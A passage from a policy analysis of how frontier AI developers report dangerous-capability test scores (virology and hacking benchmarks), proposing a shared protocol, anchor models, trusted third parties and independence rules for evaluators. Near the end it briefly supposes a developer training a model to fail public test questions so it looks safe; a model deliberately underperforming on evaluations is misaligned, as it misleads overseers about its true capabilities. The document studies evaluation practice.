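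The number of completed items is a poor basis for ranking developers, because some omissions matter far more than others. Omitting the answer format could hide a 24-point difference on the virology test, as it did for o1, while omitting the exact wording of a multiple-choice prompt may hardly matter. A card with 14 items complete could still be useless for comparing two developers if the missing item is the one on which they differed.

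### The checklist applied to Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the VCT. The table shows how much of the checklist a reader can fill in from the card's discussion of that result:

| Item | Information in the card | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The VCT with images; number of questions not given | Partial |
| Answer format | Multiple choice; one answer or several not stated | Partial |
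| Marking | Not given | Missing |
| Attempts | Average of all trials; number of trials not given | Partial |
| Model version | Two statements that conflict | Partial |
| Safeguards | Removed, if the score came from the helpful-only version | Partial |
| Refusals | Occasional on biology tasks, even from the helpful-only version; no count for the VCT | Partial |
| Scaffold and tools | Not given | Missing |
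| Effort and limits | The software now supports effort settings; the setting used is not given | Missing |
| Prompts and practice | Not given | Missing |
| Margin of error | A 95% interval in the chart; what it covers is not stated | Partial |
| Results for each task | Not given | Missing |
| Human baseline | Experts' average of 0.221; number of experts and conditions not given | Partial |
| Level of concern | 0.221 or higher; date chosen not given | Partial |
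| Other runs | Old and new software compared for two earlier models; several snapshots tested, but one score given | Partial |

So the result has ten partial entries, five missing ones and no complete ones. Some of the missing details are easy to find or infer. SecureBio gives the length of the full test, and the experts' average comes from the stricter answer format, so Anthropic probably used that format too. Anthropic also refers readers to its earlier cards for detailed test descriptions. This earns no credit under STREAM's rules, but a patient reader could recover some of the missing facts.

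The conflict over the model version is harder to resolve. Anthropic states in its summary that it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it explains that its automated tests for known biological weapons, which include the VCT, tended to trigger refusals, so several of the scores come from an earlier helpful-only version. Readers can't tell which version scored 0.58, so they can't tell whether refusals lowered the score.

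The margin of error is also ambiguous, though a reader could probably tell what it covers from its width on the chart. It should extend about 5 points on either side of the score if it allows for the choice of questions, and much less if it covers only repeated runs on the same questions.

These gaps cast little doubt on Anthropic's decision about safeguards, because the score is more than twice the level of concern and Anthropic already treats the model as possibly able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons. Anthropic says in the card that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place. That is a sensible use of staff time, but it leaves less detail about the VCT, one of the few biology tests that its competitors also report.

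## Agreeing on common test conditions and who could require them

Two developers could complete every item on the checklist and still publish scores that nobody can compare. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose the limits they set on ExploitGym, but readers can't tell how Claude would have done under OpenAI's limit because Anthropic hasn't published such a run.

Developers can either disclose how they ran their tests, so that readers can see the differences, or harmonise the tests by using the same conditions. They accept disclosure more easily because each can keep testing as it likes. Disclosure is enough when readers only have to discard extra attempts, but not when the developers used different scaffolds, budgets or answer formats. Then one developer has to repeat the test under the other's conditions, or both have to agree on conditions beforehand.

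### A protocol that developers could share

A common protocol needn't replace a developer's other testing. It could cover three or four public tests and have six parts, shown here for the VCT and CyberGym:

| Part | On the VCT | On CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test version | All 322 questions with images, every correct choice required | The same 1,507 flaws, level of difficulty and grader |
| Reference run | Fixed prompt, no tools or web access, average of ten runs | One public scaffold, no web access, the same spending limit per flaw |
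| Best-effort run | Any prompt or tools, described in the system card | Any scaffold or budget, described in the system card |
| Stated safeguards | Filters off, refusals counted separately | Filters off, refusals counted separately |
| Results for each task | Right, wrong or refused, sent to a trusted party | Solved, failed or refused, with the cost, sent to a trusted party |
| Anchor model | Ten reference runs of a model that anyone can download | One reference run of the same model |

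The version number should show whether two scores come from the same test. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, suggests numbering tests like software. Going from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 would mean a significant redesign, and going to 1.0.1 would mean a bug fix. Bugs can affect scores, as Anthropic's Cybench grading errors did, so developers should rerun the anchor after every change, including bug fixes.

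The spending limit needs a rule for models that don't have a public price yet. Developers could use the price of their previous model, for example.

A government institute or a nonprofit evaluator could hold the results for each task, compare two models question by question, and publish only the gap between their scores and its margin of error. That way, neither developer would see the other's results.

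The reference runs would be fairly cheap. If CyberGym costs about as much per task as Vals AI's CyberBench, one pass through all 1,507 flaws would cost roughly $2,000 for GPT-6 Sol and $13,000 for the most expensive model Vals AI lists. The anchor would add a second, probably smaller cost.

### What an anchor model reveals

An anchor model is one that every developer tests alongside its own. A model with downloadable weights works well because all the developers can run the same version, and its maker can't change or withdraw it. If developer A measures the anchor at 40% and developer B at 48%, the 8-point difference must come from their methods or from chance.

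A reader can then subtract the same difference from the gap between the developers' own models, as in this invented example:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model | 55% | 66% | 11 points |
| Anchor model | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| Own model minus anchor | 15 points | 18 points | 3 points |

Most of B's apparent 11-point lead may therefore come from its method. Chance is unlikely to explain the anchor difference on the VCT. SecureBio's repeated runs of GPT-5.5 suggest a standard error of about 1 point for a single run on the same questions, or about 1.4 points for the difference between two runs. The remaining 3-point gap is less certain because it depends on four scores. Its standard error would be about 2 points with single runs and 0.6 points with ten runs of each model.

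The correction assumes that a method affects the anchor and the developers' own models equally, which is often false. On CyberGym, for example, extended reasoning helped GPT-5 far more than Claude Sonnet 4. Using several anchors of different strengths would show how far to trust the correction. An 8-point correction is reasonable if three anchors' scores differ between the developers by 7, 8 and 9 points, but no single correction is adequate if they differ by 2, 8 and 15 points.

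The correction also shrinks for scores near the top of a test. Under the Rasch model, the change in method that raises one AI model's score from 40% to 48% would raise another's from 85% to only about 89%. Subtracting 8 points from the stronger model's score would therefore remove about twice the right amount.

An anchor also can't reveal that a developer has handicapped only its own model. Suppose A runs the anchor properly but gives its own model a prompt that lowers its score by 10 points. The anchor score looks normal, so the corrected score still understates the model's ability by 10 points. To rule this out, the trusted party would need the logs of both runs to confirm that A used the same prompt and settings. Refusals can cause a similar error. If the anchor never refuses, its scores won't show that A counts refusals as wrong answers while B excludes them.

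The same downloaded model can behave differently on different computers. The Network warns that companies hosting a model may compress it to save money or set it up incorrectly, and that either can change its abilities. The protocol should therefore specify the exact weights file, the numerical precision and the software that runs the model.

A developer could use an anchor without waiting for an agreement. It could publish its own result for a well-known downloadable model next to each dangerous-capability score. Any competitor that ran the same model would then link the two sets of results.

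### What the industry and governments have agreed so far

The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place for developers to agree on a protocol. Its paper *Frontier Capability Assessments* already lists good practices for comparing models, such as using the same prompting techniques on each and testing them at similar stages of development. But it describes these as emerging industry practices, meant mainly for a developer comparing a new model with an earlier one. It doesn't specify a scaffold, a budget or an answer format for all Forum members to use.

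The Frontier Model Forum's later work has moved towards outside checks and particular risks. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can confirm a developer's evaluations or add independent methods. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the first report in the series to cover a single kind of risk. Such a report would be a natural place to set out shared test settings, since hacking and virology tests need different ones.

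The Network's guidance, published in July 2026, deals with comparability more directly. Its ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network says testers should always mark answers the same way, with the same criteria and graders. How strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on their goal, because testers who use a prompt that suits a model badly learn little about what it could do with a better one. That supports a reference run and a best-effort run, with the same marking for both.

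The guidance also has a rule against tuning a set-up on the questions used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of a test for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. On Cybench that would leave only 8 to 12 challenges, and a score near 50% on ten challenges has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. For small tests, developers would do better to tune on a different set of tasks and report results on the whole test.

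The guidance has two large gaps for comparing developers. It is written for outside evaluators rather than the companies that publish system cards, and it leaves out agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Most of the hacking and autonomy tests are agentic. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network plans to pay particular attention to agentic abilities next.

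### AEF-1 and the independence of evaluators

A common protocol also needs outside evaluators whom rival developers trust with their results. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, wrote AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. It bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and includes a checklist of questions about such conflicts. Early adopters included METR, SecureBio and Transluce, another evaluation nonprofit.

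In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signers want these evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees and to control what they publish, apart from temporary redactions for reasons such as security. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms that should become standard. These conditions would make an evaluator's findings more credible, but two independent evaluators could work under all of them and still test two models with different settings.

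The independence rules have also drawn criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses someone who has just left the company or hopes to join it. One person who assessed Anthropic for METR before Anthropic's stock market listing was discussing a job with the company, but METR could still answer "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this example, so METR seems to have been more open than the checklist required.

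AEF-1 has another gap that matters especially for comparisons between companies. It bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman finds no express ban on control by a rival. The evaluator would, however, have to disclose a rival's ownership stake. Anthropic invested in the evaluation company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Nothing in the public announcements shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a rival's stake would be a serious problem in an organisation that held every developer's results.

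These gaps look easy to close. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and a similar rule could cover recent jobs and consulting. The rule for a trusted party should also exclude any organisation in which a participating developer has a financial stake.

### What laws and voluntary pledges require

None of the main rules requires developers to publish scores from the same test under the same conditions:

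| Rule | Status | What it requires on test reporting | Comparable scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act | Evaluation results in a report to the EU's AI Office | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public summary of assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Not required |
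| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | Not required |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No duty to publish scores in its reported terms | Not required |

The EU comes closest to requiring common test conditions. The Network notes that the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test is reproducible if someone else could repeat it and get a consistent result, so two developers could both meet that requirement with different tests. Developers also send most of the detail to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

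The AI Act itself provides a stronger basis for a common protocol. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art," but it doesn't name any protocols. If European regulators endorsed one for virology or hacking, developers, including those that haven't signed the Code, would have a strong reason to use it.

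SB 53 places its most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They can choose their own tests and redact trade secrets. But they must explain how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so a widely accepted protocol would be hard for them to ignore.

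The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to replicate their tests. The governor and lawmakers then agreed to bring the act closer to California's law, which has no such rule. Even the original version would only have improved disclosure, since each developer could still have run a different test.

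The White House Accord is mostly about how companies organise their safety work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An auditor could do that for each company without giving any two companies' models the same test.

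The federal government might achieve more by running the tests itself. An executive order from June 2026 lets companies submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Federal testers could give every submitted model the same tests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the administration already controls releases through something close to a licensing system, run in near-total secrecy. If so, officials could require a common protocol now, but the public might never see the scores.

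Congress could also create a body to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies, and collect fees from companies that opt in. Developers would no longer choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse could require auditors to follow a common protocol to be accredited. This would also partly answer the question of who audits the auditors, which Desai raises in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

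### Objections to a common protocol

Developers can train for a fixed test without copying its questions, by generating similar ones. Canada's AI safety institute warns in the ISED article that evaluators can greatly reduce this risk only by keeping a large share of a test private. Impartial outsiders could hold the private questions. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

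An anchor released before the test can help detect such training. Suppose the anchor scores 40% on the public questions and 39% on the private ones, while a new model scores 70% and 55%. The two sets seem about equally hard for the anchor, so the new model was probably trained on the public questions or ones like them. A developer that wanted to look safe might instead train its model to fail the public questions, in which case the model would do better on the private ones.

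Protocols also age quickly. NIST left specific test methods out of its outline for a general AI testing standard because AI and the methods for testing it are changing so fast. GPT-6 Astra saturated ExploitBench about four months after the test came out. A protocol should therefore have a date for its next revision, and developers should run the anchor on both the old and new versions to link them. The anchor will also need replacing, because a model's score shows little about the test method when it is near zero on a harder test.

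Developers may worry that agreeing on tests with competitors would break antitrust law. Agreeing on how to measure should carry much less legal risk than agreeing to delay products or fix prices, and American law gives recognised standards bodies some protection. Exchanging results for unreleased models is riskier because it could reveal a developer's plans to its rivals, which is another reason to send the results to a trusted party. Developers have managed some cooperation of this kind through the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

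Each developer would run the tests on its own computers, which reduces the security risk because a helpful-only model would never have to leave the company. The logs are more sensitive because they could contain working attacks or hazardous biological information. The trusted party could inspect them on the developer's premises and take away only the pass/fail results.

The shared scaffold will also work poorly with some models, and a developer might quote the resulting low reference score as evidence of safety. The protocol can forbid this. Decisions about safeguards should rest on the higher of the reference and best-effort scores, and developers should have to publish both together. If the best-effort score is lower than the reference score by more than chance would explain, the developer should have to find out why before relying on either.
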